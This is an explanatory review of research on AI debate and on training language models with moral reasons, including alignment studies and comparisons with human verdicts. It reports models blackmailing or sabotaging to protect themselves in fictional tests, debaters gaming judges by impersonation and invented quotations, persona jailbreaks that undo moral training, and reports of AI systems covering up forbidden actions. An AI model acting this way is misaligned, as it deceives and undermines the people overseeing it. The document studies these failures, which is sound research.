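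Judges who explained their choice by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. In the phone case, the physical evidence would be the bruises. They can support a claim about danger, but a judge can't use them to decide how much danger justifies reading somebody's messages.

A judge's own opinion is another source of bias. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a general belief about a technical topic and then had it judge a debate on that topic. After the debate, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Some other models did better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with false beliefs improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. A judge that already believes partners should have no secrets might therefore be more convinced of it after a good debate.

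Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority who had the right answer gave it up in 16.5% of cases, while those with the wrong answer corrected it in only 8.6%. In panels of different models with different personas, they gave up the right answer in 11.1% of cases and corrected the wrong one in 27.8%. People did best when several judges voted independently and the confident ones were given more weight, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the case after the debate added nothing. A developer who wants a panel to select moral arguments would probably do better to collect separate votes from varied judges than to have them agree on a winner.

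### When the honest side loses

Even an unbiased judge can reach the wrong verdict. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a simplified debate in which each side reveals a limited number of true facts and a judge estimates the answer by reasoning correctly from them. The honest side struggles on some questions. Some of these are unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other. Others allow distracting evidence, where one side raises an objection in a single turn and the other needs several turns to answer it.

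Suppose that the woman may look only if five conditions all hold: the danger is real, asking has failed, nobody else can help, looking won't alert whoever is making the threat, and she reads only what she needs to. Suppose also that all five do hold, but the judge initially gives each a 50% chance and each debater can establish only three facts. The honest debater establishes three of the conditions, and the opponent spends its turns on irrelevant facts. Two conditions remain open, so the judge gives a 25% probability (0.5 × 0.5) that the woman may look, although the right answer is yes.

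In this example, the judge arrives at 25% whichever side speaks first. Kovařík and Carey recommend distrusting a debate if reversing the order changes the result much, because in their model the possible error is then at least half the size of the change. But the result here is 75 points from the truth even though it doesn't change. Similarly, a model that always chooses privacy never flips, but that doesn't show its choices are right.

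Sometimes the honest side makes the right argument but the judge doesn't use it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) analyses 24 debates in which the strongest judging model was wrong. In 11 of the 12 that tested logical reasoning, the judge made its own error in logic, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw. In six of the 12 that tested general knowledge, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a convenient interpretation. Moral questions leave much more room for convenient interpretations, for example of what counts as a sign of danger.

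Better protocols can remove some of these problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol that makes honesty the best strategy on every question, whereas an earlier protocol guaranteed this on all but a small fraction. The guarantee assumes that a debater can correctly break a claim down into smaller ones, which is doubtful when the claim is about how to weigh safety against privacy.

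Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that, even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true arguments to present and how to frame them. A debater could win the phone case with true statements that also make the partner look untrustworthy, and the training data would include that slant.

### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

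The best evidence that debate can protect a judge comes from the mathematics experiment in which Kenton and colleagues added a critic. The critic raised peak accuracy by only about two points (from 72.6% to 74.7%), and its main benefit was keeping the judge reliable. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or declared the problem flawed, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation. This behaviour didn't appear with a critic.

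The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left less room to explain a subtle error. Moral arguments would probably suffer more from such a limit, since stating exceptions takes words. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and used capital letters for emphasis. Instructing it to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because it was rewarded only for winning.

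Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side, without a critic, and rewarding the better one. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared all of their moral arguments side by side, and ethics has no answer key that could have shown them whether the same thing was happening.

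Kenton and colleagues warn that value judgements may be different, because a judge without an objective truth to refer to may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a plausible one. Details of their experiment support this. The judging model could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself, so it had a way to check what the debaters told it. The critic sometimes quibbled over ambiguous wording, but this rarely won most of the judge's votes, presumably because the problem still had one right answer. In a debate about the phone, the whole dispute could be over what "threatened" means, and the judge could not settle it by calculation.

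According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling good answers from bad ones and the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check. For mathematics or code, a developer can test both conditions before training starts. For moral questions, the developer would first need cases with agreed answers, and people's verdicts are the only obvious source.

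## What training on reasons does to behaviour

Good reasons for a norm, whoever wrote and selected them, are worth training on only if the model then behaves better in cases that the training data didn't cover. The closest test comes from Anthropic researchers, who trained models on data with and without reasons and measured what the models did afterwards. Those reasons were more about how AI models should behave than about everyday norms such as the one on private messages, and they didn't come from debates.

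### Refusing a temptation, with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to correct a fault in Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes did something seriously wrong in fictional tests to protect itself or its goals. In one test, its instructions were to serve American interests, and it read emails revealing that Kyle, who was about to delete it, was having an affair. It sometimes threatened to expose him. Across three tests, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

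The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts, or about 30 million tokens (words and word fragments), in which an assistant resists a similar temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting transcripts by the scores of a preference model, which Anthropic uses to reward responses in its ordinary training, worked even less well. The researchers think these scores were a poor guide to how an AI should behave in such situations.

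They then changed how they generated the transcripts. They told the model writing the responses to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly and within the rules, and object to unjust rules while leaving the decision to people. They removed this instruction before training, so the model being trained saw only the responses. These contained more explicit ethical reasoning, and training on the best set lowered the rate to about 3%.

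Excerpts from the transcripts show the difference. In a response written without the instruction, an assistant that inspects fishing vessels could sabotage a rival system. It writes at length about vessel safety and rejects the sabotage in a sentence or two. In a response written with the instruction, an assistant could falsify its performance data. It notes that this would break the rules, admits that the performance measure is unfair, and decides to document the problem and object through the proper channels. Both assistants refuse, so a dataset of verdicts would record them identically.

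The instruction also changed what the assistants did besides refusing, such as reporting the problem, so some of the improvement may come from better conduct rather than better reasons. The amount of data explains little of the improvement, since the researchers got similar results after cutting each dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

### Advice to people in dilemmas

Training on scenarios that resemble the test may teach a model only to pass the test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a second dataset in which the assistant advises a user who has the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The woman who could find out about a threat by reading her partner's messages would be an example.

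| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, with one twenty-eighth of the text. It also carried over better to a broader automated audit that did not resemble the training data. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misbehaviour on that audit, whereas training on refusals alone had not improved the audit results. Anthropic saw something similar with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone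 in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than later models did.

Kutasov and colleagues generated the advice in six steps.

1. They divided Anthropic's constitution into short sections.
2. For each section, a model invented scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem that matters a fair amount.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed the draft and improved it, for instance by removing details that no real user would give.
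5. Claude wrote an answer under an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude read the whole exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

In one of the resulting exchanges, a security specialist at a power company wants automated defences to act on more of the network without human approval. The current limit is 10% of capacity, and attackers are exploiting the delay that approval causes. The answer contains no recommended limit, because the choice depends on knowledge of the grid and belongs with the people responsible for it. It includes a question about what went wrong in 2019, when an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and a suggestion to automate only easily reversed measures. This resembles the fourth turn of the phone debate, where the protection debater stated the conditions under which the woman may look.

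The researchers left out some steps to see which mattered. Without the review of the user's message, the misbehaviour rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite, it was 19%, almost as high as before training. The first answers probably contained reasons too, because Claude wrote them under an instruction to follow the constitution, yet training on them hardly helped. This complicates the idea that reasons make the difference. The rewrite could have improved the reasons, the advice or the tone, and the experiment does not separate these.

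In the two experiments, the large gains came when a model wrote better text, not when a judge selected from existing transcripts. If debate helps at all, it may help more by supplying objections to use in revising a text than by producing a winner.

### Why this supports reasons but not debate

In the advice dataset, one model wrote the answers and revised them. The revision resembles a critic's work, but no opponent was assigned to find flaws, and the first writer never replied. The standard for the revision also came mostly from people. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, Amanda Askell wrote most of that document, with contributions from other people inside and outside the company and from several Claude models.

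The constitution gives reasons for its rules because Anthropic thinks judgement, together with a few well-explained rules, generalises better than unexplained constraints. In its example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't help the person, could learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Similarly, a model trained never to discuss another person's messages might learn to avoid trouble and have nothing to offer the woman whose partner has bruises.

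Debates would have to supply something that this process lacks. The warning that somebody may be checking the partner's phone is a plausible example, since no general document would include it and a lone writer might miss it. But a careful reviewer with the same facts might think of it too. And if a judge chose the debate's best arguments, its stylistic preferences, such as for "must" and "should", would also enter the data.

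Kutasov and colleagues list other limits. They worked mainly with small and mid-sized Claude models in Anthropic's training system, and say that their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning. They also switched off the private reasoning that the models do before answering, so "reasoning" in their results means the explanation shown to the user. They did not ask people whether the trained models' advice was right, so the results show only that training on reasons can change behaviour in tests whose right answers the researchers already knew.

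### Training in one ethical theory

Moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer, but an ethical theory can supply one. *MoralReason* trained the small model Qwen3-4B to follow a single theory and tested it on dilemmas it had not seen. Claude Sonnet 4 had decided which action each theory recommends. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will. Claude's utilitarian reasoning favoured killing him, while its deontological and virtue-ethical reasoning favoured refusing. The researchers kept only the 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, using 119 for training and 50 for testing.

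The formula for the model's reward was:

reward = decision score + min(0.3 × number of keywords, 2).

The decision score was 3 for the action that the theory recommends, −1 for the other action and −3 for an unclear answer. A model could add up to 2 points to its reward by using keywords associated with the theory, whether or not they supported its decision. The keywords could not make up for a wrong decision, because a wrong decision with seven keywords earned 1 point and a correct one with none earned 3.

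The researchers measured success by comparing how often the model's choices matched each theory. If s is the share of choices that match theory f, then

score(f) = e^(s_f/τ) / Σ e^(s/τ),

where the sum covers all three theories and τ controls how strongly the formula exaggerates differences. Training towards utilitarianism raised that theory's score from 0.207 to 0.964. Training towards deontology raised its score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training towards virtue ethics achieved nothing, and its score fell from a starting value of 0.586.

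The model could score 0.964 while making the utilitarian choice much less than 96% of the time. If τ were 0.1, for example, a model that matched utilitarianism in 80% of cases and each of the other theories in 40% would score about 0.965. The reported figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they are the best scores each model reached on the 50 test dilemmas during training. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

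The results suggest that a model trained on decisions and reasons for a little over a hundred dilemmas can apply what it learned to new dilemmas from the same collection. They don't show that the reasons helped, because the researchers didn't train a comparison model on decisions alone.

### Trained models under pressure

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) made the comparison that MoralReason lacks, using a different task. Three open models repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Some models received extra reward for moral actions and others for moral reasoning, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored from 0 to 4.

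Singh then gave the models short stories and asked them to choose among four options in each. In one story, the choice was whether to sell scarce medicine to a poor family or to a rich customer. An ethical score from 0 to 1 measured how harmful, deceptive or selfish the choices were, so lower is better. Some of the stories came with a persona attack, an instruction to adopt a character or outlook that rejects morality. One attack claimed scientific authority for ignoring moral intuitions, and another told the model to play Lord Varys, the spymaster in *Game of Thrones*.

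In the largest model, Gemma-2-27B, the attacks raised the average score by 0.162 before moral training, by 0.031 after training on moral reasoning, and by 0.032 after training that rewarded actions. Singh then repeated the test with 205 stories and included attacks in a quarter of the training games, but never the attack with Varys. One control model went through the same training with random rewards.

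| Reward for Gemma-2-27B | Rise in score under attack | Score while playing Varys |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.175 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.168 | 0.282 |
| Moral actions | 0.045 | 0.197 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.030 | 0.167 |

The random reward had almost no effect, so exposure to the attacks alone does not explain the improvement. Rewarding reasoning worked slightly better than rewarding actions here, but the models already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds, so the action reward applied to only 10 of 3,040 responses, while the reasoning reward applied to all of them. The advantage may come from how often the model received feedback rather than from what the feedback was about.

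Asking the trained models to play a named character still undid much of the training. When they played Varys, a scheming spymaster, their scores were about four times as high as without an attack. An unnamed fictional character of the kind used in training had almost no effect. A jealous partner who told the model to play Varys might therefore still get advice on secretly reading the other person's messages.

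The gain in resistance came with a loss of accuracy. On 200 yes-or-no questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement, Gemma-2-27B answered 78% correctly before training and 66.5% after either kind of moral reward. Singh checked that the model was still giving readable answers, so the 11.5-point drop came from changed judgements. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, stayed at about 63% but gained little measurable resistance. Resistance to bad arguments and accuracy on moral questions are evidently separate goals, and data that improves one may damage the other.

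Singh did not check the judge's scores against human judgement and acknowledges that the model may have learned the judge's preferences. An even smaller model, with about 2 billion parameters, had received nearly identical scores for everything it wrote. Singh interprets this to mean that such a model learns to talk morally without acting differently. This gap between talk and behaviour seems to close in larger models, so a developer who first tests debate-made data on a small model might wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

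### How far good behaviour spreads

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach the constitution without examples of an assistant at work. They had models write documents about it, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and stories about AI characters who act well and explain their decisions. Training on a large collection of these, together with ordinary conversations, reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Training on the same documents rewritten as questions and answers taught the constitution's contents less well, so the format mattered as well as the reasons.

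The trained model described its views differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself, so developers should be cautious about inferring a model's values from its answers. It is easier for a model to learn the reasons a character would give than to act on them as its own.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much less encouraging results. In March 2026, researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AI systems choose the right action and the text gives a reason for rejecting the alternative. They trained a second copy on documents in which AI systems choose the wrong action, and a third skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and programming problems, with no safety training.

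On questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on good examples behaved best and the copy trained on bad examples worst, as one would expect. In more realistic conversations, these two copies behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. The researchers suggest that the documents may have made AI misbehaviour more prominent to the models, whether the characters in them behaved well or badly.

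OpenAI's results conflict with Anthropic's less than it seems. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, similar to Anthropic's largest collection, but Anthropic's documents described one particular character in detail, and its later training included examples of good conduct, which OpenAI deliberately left out. The blackmail test, which both companies used in some form, was also one of the few on which OpenAI's model did better after training on text about good behaviour than after training on text about bad behaviour.

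Another OpenAI team found that good behaviour can spread widely without any special emphasis on reasons. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations about subjects such as health, law and business. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, covering traits such as honesty, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. The model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations than one trained on ordinary data with the same computing power, by 9.1 percentage points on average.

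When the researchers limited the special data to health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations about other subjects. For example, it avoided cheating on impossible programming tasks 40% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the ordinary model. The experiment doesn't show that reasons are unimportant, because criteria for honesty or fairness may well reward answers that give reasons. But it does offer another explanation for Anthropic's results, which is that models learn more from hard, varied cases with a good standard of judgement than from many similar ones. Kutasov and colleagues also found that variety helped. Their model improved faster on the tests when its training conversations included descriptions of tools, even though it never used them.

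A model may score well on moral tests even though little has changed inside it. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) reports that training four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on preference pairs quickly raised the accuracy of their moral judgements to about 69% to 78%. But the way the models grouped moral situations internally did not become more like the way people's judgements grouped them. A model trained this way could say that secret reading is wrong and still not treat reading someone's phone and reading their diary as similar cases. Singh found that moral rewards changed the internal workings of Gemma-2-27B much more than random rewards did, but didn't test whether the changes brought the model closer to people's moral categories.

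Anthropic's assessment has become more cautious since May 2026. Lindsey (2026) wrote *Interpretability team priorities update* in December for the Anthropic group that studies what happens inside models. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These failures are consistent with the result that advice with reasons generalises better than plain refusals, but they show that better generalisation can still fall well short of what a developer needs.

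### The missing comparison

None of these experiments shows whether debates are worth paying for. A developer could test this directly by training copies of one model on the same moral cases, with the same verdicts and amount of text, and varying only the source of the reasons.

| Version of the data | Where the reasons come from |
|---|---|
| Verdicts only | No reasons |
| Human | People write them |
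| Single model | One model drafts and revises them |
| Debate | Two models argue, and a writer turns the result into an answer |
| Mismatched | Reasons from a different case with the same verdict |

OpenAI's results are the reason for including the mismatched version. If a model learns as much from reasons that don't fit the case, it is benefiting from moral vocabulary or exposure to the subject. The verdicts have to match across versions because a debate may change them, and an improvement could then come from better verdicts alone.

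A fair comparison between debate and a single model needs more than an equal amount of training text. Four debate turns of 200 words produce 800 words before anyone writes the answer, so the single model should have the same 800 words to draft, criticise and revise its own work. Otherwise, an advantage for debate might come only from extra thinking, as Batra and colleagues' control with solitary reconsideration helped to show. The same writer should also put every version into its final form, at the same length, so that differences in style don't decide the result.

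Having people write the reasons would take the most work. Matching the three million tokens of Anthropic's advice dataset would require roughly 2.25 million words, or about 4,500 hours of writing at 500 words an hour. A smaller set would be more practical, but its effect might be too small to detect.

The choice of test matters even more, because Kutasov and colleagues' single-model method already reduced misbehaviour to about 1% on their test, which leaves debate little room to improve. Even reliably distinguishing a 3% rate from a 1% rate takes around 760 independent test answers for each version, and the researchers would need to repeat each training run because results vary between runs.

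A better test would concentrate on exceptions, which are what debate seems most likely to add. Researchers could write pairs of cases that differ in one fact. In one pair, the partner's bruises have a known and innocent cause, or they don't. In another, the partner's phone is black or silver. A model that understands the norm should change its advice in the first pair and not in the second, which suggests a simple measure:

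sensitivity = P(advice changes | relevant fact changes) − P(advice changes | irrelevant fact changes).

A model that changes its advice for 70% of the relevant facts and 10% of the irrelevant ones scores 0.6, the difference between the two rates. A model that always defends privacy scores 0, however firmly it argues, and so does one that changes its advice at random. People would have to decide beforehand which facts are relevant, because if a model decided, the test would favour whichever version of the data came from a similar model.

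## Comparing verdicts and values with human judgement

After training a model on arguments from debates, the developer's last step is to give the same dilemmas to the model and to people. Suppose 32 people read about the woman and her partner's phone, and 18 say that looking is acceptable. If the model answers "acceptable" every time, whether it has done well depends on the measure.

### Three measures

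Majority agreement is the share of dilemmas on which a model gives the verdict that most people gave. Some matches happen by chance, so researchers often add Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people read 100 everyday dilemmas and decided which action was preferable. One pair agreed 65% of the time, and since chance would produce about 50%, their kappa was 0.30. The three agreed much more (kappa 0.92) on what would benefit the person described, so they may have disagreed mainly about how much that benefit should count. Because their verdicts differed, no model could agree closely with all three.

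The second measure is the gap between the shares of "acceptable" answers:

gap = |share of people who say "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that say "acceptable"|.

In the phone example, the gap is |18/32 − 32/32|, or 0.44, although majority agreement is perfect. A second model that said "acceptable" in 14 of its 32 answers would have a gap of only 0.125, but its usual verdict would be the opposite of the human majority's. The two measures therefore rank these models in opposite orders.

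Normalised entropy measures how widely a set of reasons spreads across different values:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K,

where pₖ is the share of all mentions that go to value k, and K is the number of values on the list. H is 0 if every reason cites the same value and 1 if the mentions spread evenly over the whole list. If half the reasons in the phone case appeal to privacy and half to safety, and the list has 60 values, H is log 2 / log 60, or 0.17. The formula ignores which values these are, so reasons that cited only punctuality and tradition would score the same.

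### Dilemmas from an online forum

The gap and the entropy both come from *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026), a study of real disputes. It uses posts from the second half of 2024 on the same Reddit forum that Sachdeva and van Nuenen drew on for their debates. Commenters there usually explain their verdicts.

Sycophancy could distort the comparison, and models may also have memorised posts during training. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post without the forum's typical wording. They then had it check three times whether the new version still looked like a forum post, and kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as one. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma.

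Rewriting a post can change what it is about, so one group of people answered questions about the original posts and another about the rewritten ones. Their answers matched 86% to 92% of the time. The rewriting also reduced sycophancy. On the original posts, models matched the commenters well when over 90% of them supported the poster, but much less well when over 90% condemned the poster. On the rewritten posts, models did about equally well in both cases.

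Ten models from six families then judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The average gap was about 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. A "council", which took each answer from a randomly chosen model, had the smallest gap, at 0.22. Giving a model a persona with an age and gender typical of the forum produced a gap of 0.29. This is discouraging for debates that rely on demographic personas to represent different views.

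Models came much closer to people's answers in easy cases than in hard ones, which the averages don't show. The gap was small when at least nine in ten commenters agreed. In the most divided dilemmas, it was about 0.3 for the council and 0.34 for the GPT models, because even the best models often gave the same verdict every time.

An average gap of 0.25 is also less impressive than it sounds. The researchers sorted the dilemmas into five groups of nearly equal size, from almost evenly split to almost unanimous. If agreement varies evenly within each group, a model that always chose the majority's verdict would have an average gap of 0.25. So would a model that said "acceptable" exactly half the time, whatever the dilemma. Neither strategy would show a user how divided people are, yet the GPT models did no better on average than either one. Researchers should report the gap alongside majority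 agreement and break both down by how much people agree.

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that models and people gave. A model extracted 3,783 different expressions of value from the rationales, and an algorithm, GPT-4o-mini and five annotators reduced these to 60 values. The ten values that the models cited most made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values appear in both lists, so the models mostly cite values that are also popular with people, but they cite other values less often than people do. Autonomy accounts for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People were more likely than the models to bring up inclusivity, convenience and communication.

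The average entropy was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. If the researchers normalised by the full list of 60 values, this is like spreading the reasons evenly over ten values for people and six or seven for models. In the phone case, a model might appeal to the partner's autonomy in all 32 answers, while some of the 32 people would ask why the couple can't talk to each other. Part of the difference may come from comparing 32 people, who each write differently, with repeated answers from one model, which has its own habitual vocabulary.

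### Sampling from people's values

The researchers tried to narrow the gap with Dynamic Moral Profiling, a four-step method that changes only the prompt.

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in people's rationales. Call this distribution G₀.
2. For each topic, such as family or money, estimate a separate distribution Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(αG₀). The Dirichlet is a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. A large α keeps each topic close to the overall pattern, and a small α lets it vary more.
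3. For each human judgement of a dilemma, draw one profile of a few values from the topic's distribution, with weights that add up to 1.
4. Tell the model to judge the dilemma by that profile alone, and repeat for every profile.

In the phone example, one profile might give privacy a weight of 0.6, autonomy 0.3 and care 0.1, while another gives most of the weight to safety. With the first profile, the model would probably object to looking at the phone, and with the second it would probably accept it. The profiles contain no verdicts, so a model could still give its usual answer and justify it with whatever values it received.

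The average gap between the models' judgements and human judgements fell from 22 points to 8, and in the most divided dilemmas from 31 to 5. The models' top ten values accounted for 51.3% of mentions, down from 81.6%, and entropy rose to 0.52. Profiles based on moral foundations theory, which has only six broad concerns, brought no improvement.

The 5-point figure needs some care, because in dilemmas where between 50% and 60% of people agree, answering "acceptable" half the time would also give a gap of about 5 points. The result across all dilemmas is stronger evidence, since that strategy would average 25 points. However, the researchers chose α = 10 after trying five settings, and the other four gave gaps of 11.6 to 18.2 points. On 300 new dilemmas not used to build the list of values, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, which is probably a better estimate of the method's performance.

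Even a perfect match with human verdicts would be an odd goal for an adviser, because a model that copied the 18-to-14 split would, by chance, tell some users in the woman's position that they may look and others that they may not. Russo and colleagues therefore also combined several profiles into a single answer that covers different views. In a test with 100 people, readers rated these answers better at reflecting several perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 out of 7) but preferred them overall only 51.6% of the time.

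### Who gets the kidney

People disagree with one another about hard cases, and sometimes one person can't decide. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of uncertainty using choices between two patients who need the same donated kidney. The patients differ in age, how much they drink and how many family members depend on them.

In 14 such comparisons, 17.3% of people's choices went to the patient the majority did not pick. For eight models, which answered every comparison 60 times, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. The models usually shared people's preference for younger patients and lighter drinkers. They matched people less well on dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even preferred patients with fewer of them. On harder comparisons, some models followed one attribute regardless of the rest. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient,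 while people sometimes chose an older one if the younger patient drank heavily and had been seriously ill.

The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most of the comparisons, but the models hardly used it at all. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" had some effect on a few models, but all of them were still rarely undecided.

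The same study compares models before and after fine-tuning, as a test of debate-made data would need to do. Dickerson and colleagues collected 40 decisions from each of 132 people, fine-tuned four open models on 30 of each person's decisions and tested the models on the other ten. Accuracy in predicting people's choices rose by 13 to 21 percentage points. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, went from 58.0% to 76.7% when it had to pick a patient, and from 45.2% to 65.8% when it could also flip a coin. A decision tree, a much simpler method, did about as well, at 77.6% and 64.4%.

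Training also taught the four models to flip a coin often instead of choosing, which none had done before. But more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person hadn't. A measure of overall indecision would have hidden this mismatch and shown a clear improvement. The models trained on choices alone, and adding reasons might help, because a model that had seen both sides of a hard case could learn what makes it hard.

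### Newer models and other populations

Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024 or 2025. Machidon and colleagues tested somewhat newer ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, on 500 short items from the ETHICS benchmark and compared their verdicts with those of annotators from Central Europe. The three models matched the annotators' majority on 88% to 89% of the items, with a kappa of about 0.85. The annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time.

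The reasons matched less well. For everyday wrongs, annotators and models could each select several of ten principles, such as harm, honesty or promise-keeping. The average overlap was 0.35 between a person's selection and a model's, 0.42 between two people's, and 0.69 between those of two leading models. So the models differed from people only a little more than people differed from one another, but the leading models were much more alike than people were. Three such models debating a norm may well start with much the same reasons.

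More capable models do not necessarily agree more with people. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models stories about two patients who need a kidney, one of whom had drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly. Models and people held that patient almost equally responsible for the behaviour (4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale). Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models mostly chose at random and said that deciding by past behaviour would be unfair. Longer reasoning brought most model families' judgements of responsibility closer to people's but, if anything, moved their allocation decisions further away.

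This seems to contradict the earlier kidney study, in which models avoided the coin. The way the question was framed may explain the difference. The first study listed drinking as one fact among several in a patient's profile, while the story in the second presents it as the reason to deny someone treatment, which may prompt a model to object. If so, a developer who measured indecision with only one of these designs would draw the wrong conclusion about models' general behavior.

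Few comparisons reach beyond English-speaking forums. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, tested 13 models on 847 Reddit dilemmas and 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese benchmark. The models blamed the narrator less often than people did on both the Reddit dilemmas (39.6% versus 53.6%) and the Chinese ones (29.7% versus 50%). The 50% figure is a less certain measure of public opinion because the researchers converted it from the benchmark's original "right choice" labels.

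Researchers varied the language of the story and the language in which the model reasoned. Changing the language of reasoning moved the share of blame by 7.2 percentage points on average, about twice as much as changing the language of the story (3.5 points). In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend until she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar pattern in the Moral Machine research, where models' choices match people's well in some languages and poorly in others. A developer who runs every debate in English would therefore build some of that language's effect into the training data, and a comparison with English-speaking people wouldn't reveal it.

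### Objections to matching human verdicts

Philosophers object that most of these tests treat people's answers as the truth. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that three quarters compare the models' verdicts with a reference answer. But reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so there is often no single answer to compare with. A majority's opinion may also carry no moral authority.

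Even as a summary of opinion, majority verdicts can be inconsistent. Suppose three people consider whether the partner is in danger, whether danger would justify reading the messages, and whether the woman may read them. The first answers yes to all three. The second thinks the partner is in danger but that danger wouldn't justify reading the messages, and so says she may not. The third thinks danger would justify it but sees no danger here, and also says she may not. Each person is consistent, but the majority answers are that the partner is in danger, that danger justifies reading the messages, and that the woman may not read them. A model trained on majority labels would be trained on all three of these answers, even though they contradict each other.

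Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model gives verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons and treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Only ten of the 69 papers check whether verdicts fall within an acceptable range, perhaps because someone has to set its limits. The spread of human answers can help set them. A verdict that 14 of 32 people share is hard to dismiss as unreasonable, although a rare verdict isn't necessarily wrong.

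The people in these datasets are also a narrow sample. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues reviewed 45 datasets in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* and found that the great majority of those that build on earlier work go back to three collections, ETHICS, Social-Chem-101 and Scruples. These draw mainly on crowdworkers and on Reddit, whose users are disproportionately young men in North America. The Moral Integrity Corpus, MoralDial and the Moral Stories used to train ClarityEthic all belong to this family. A model trained on one and tested on another may therefore appear to generalise when both datasets record the judgements of the same group of people. Clausen and colleagues recommend speaking of "agreement" with people rather than "accuracy", so that nobody mistakes a match for a correct answer.

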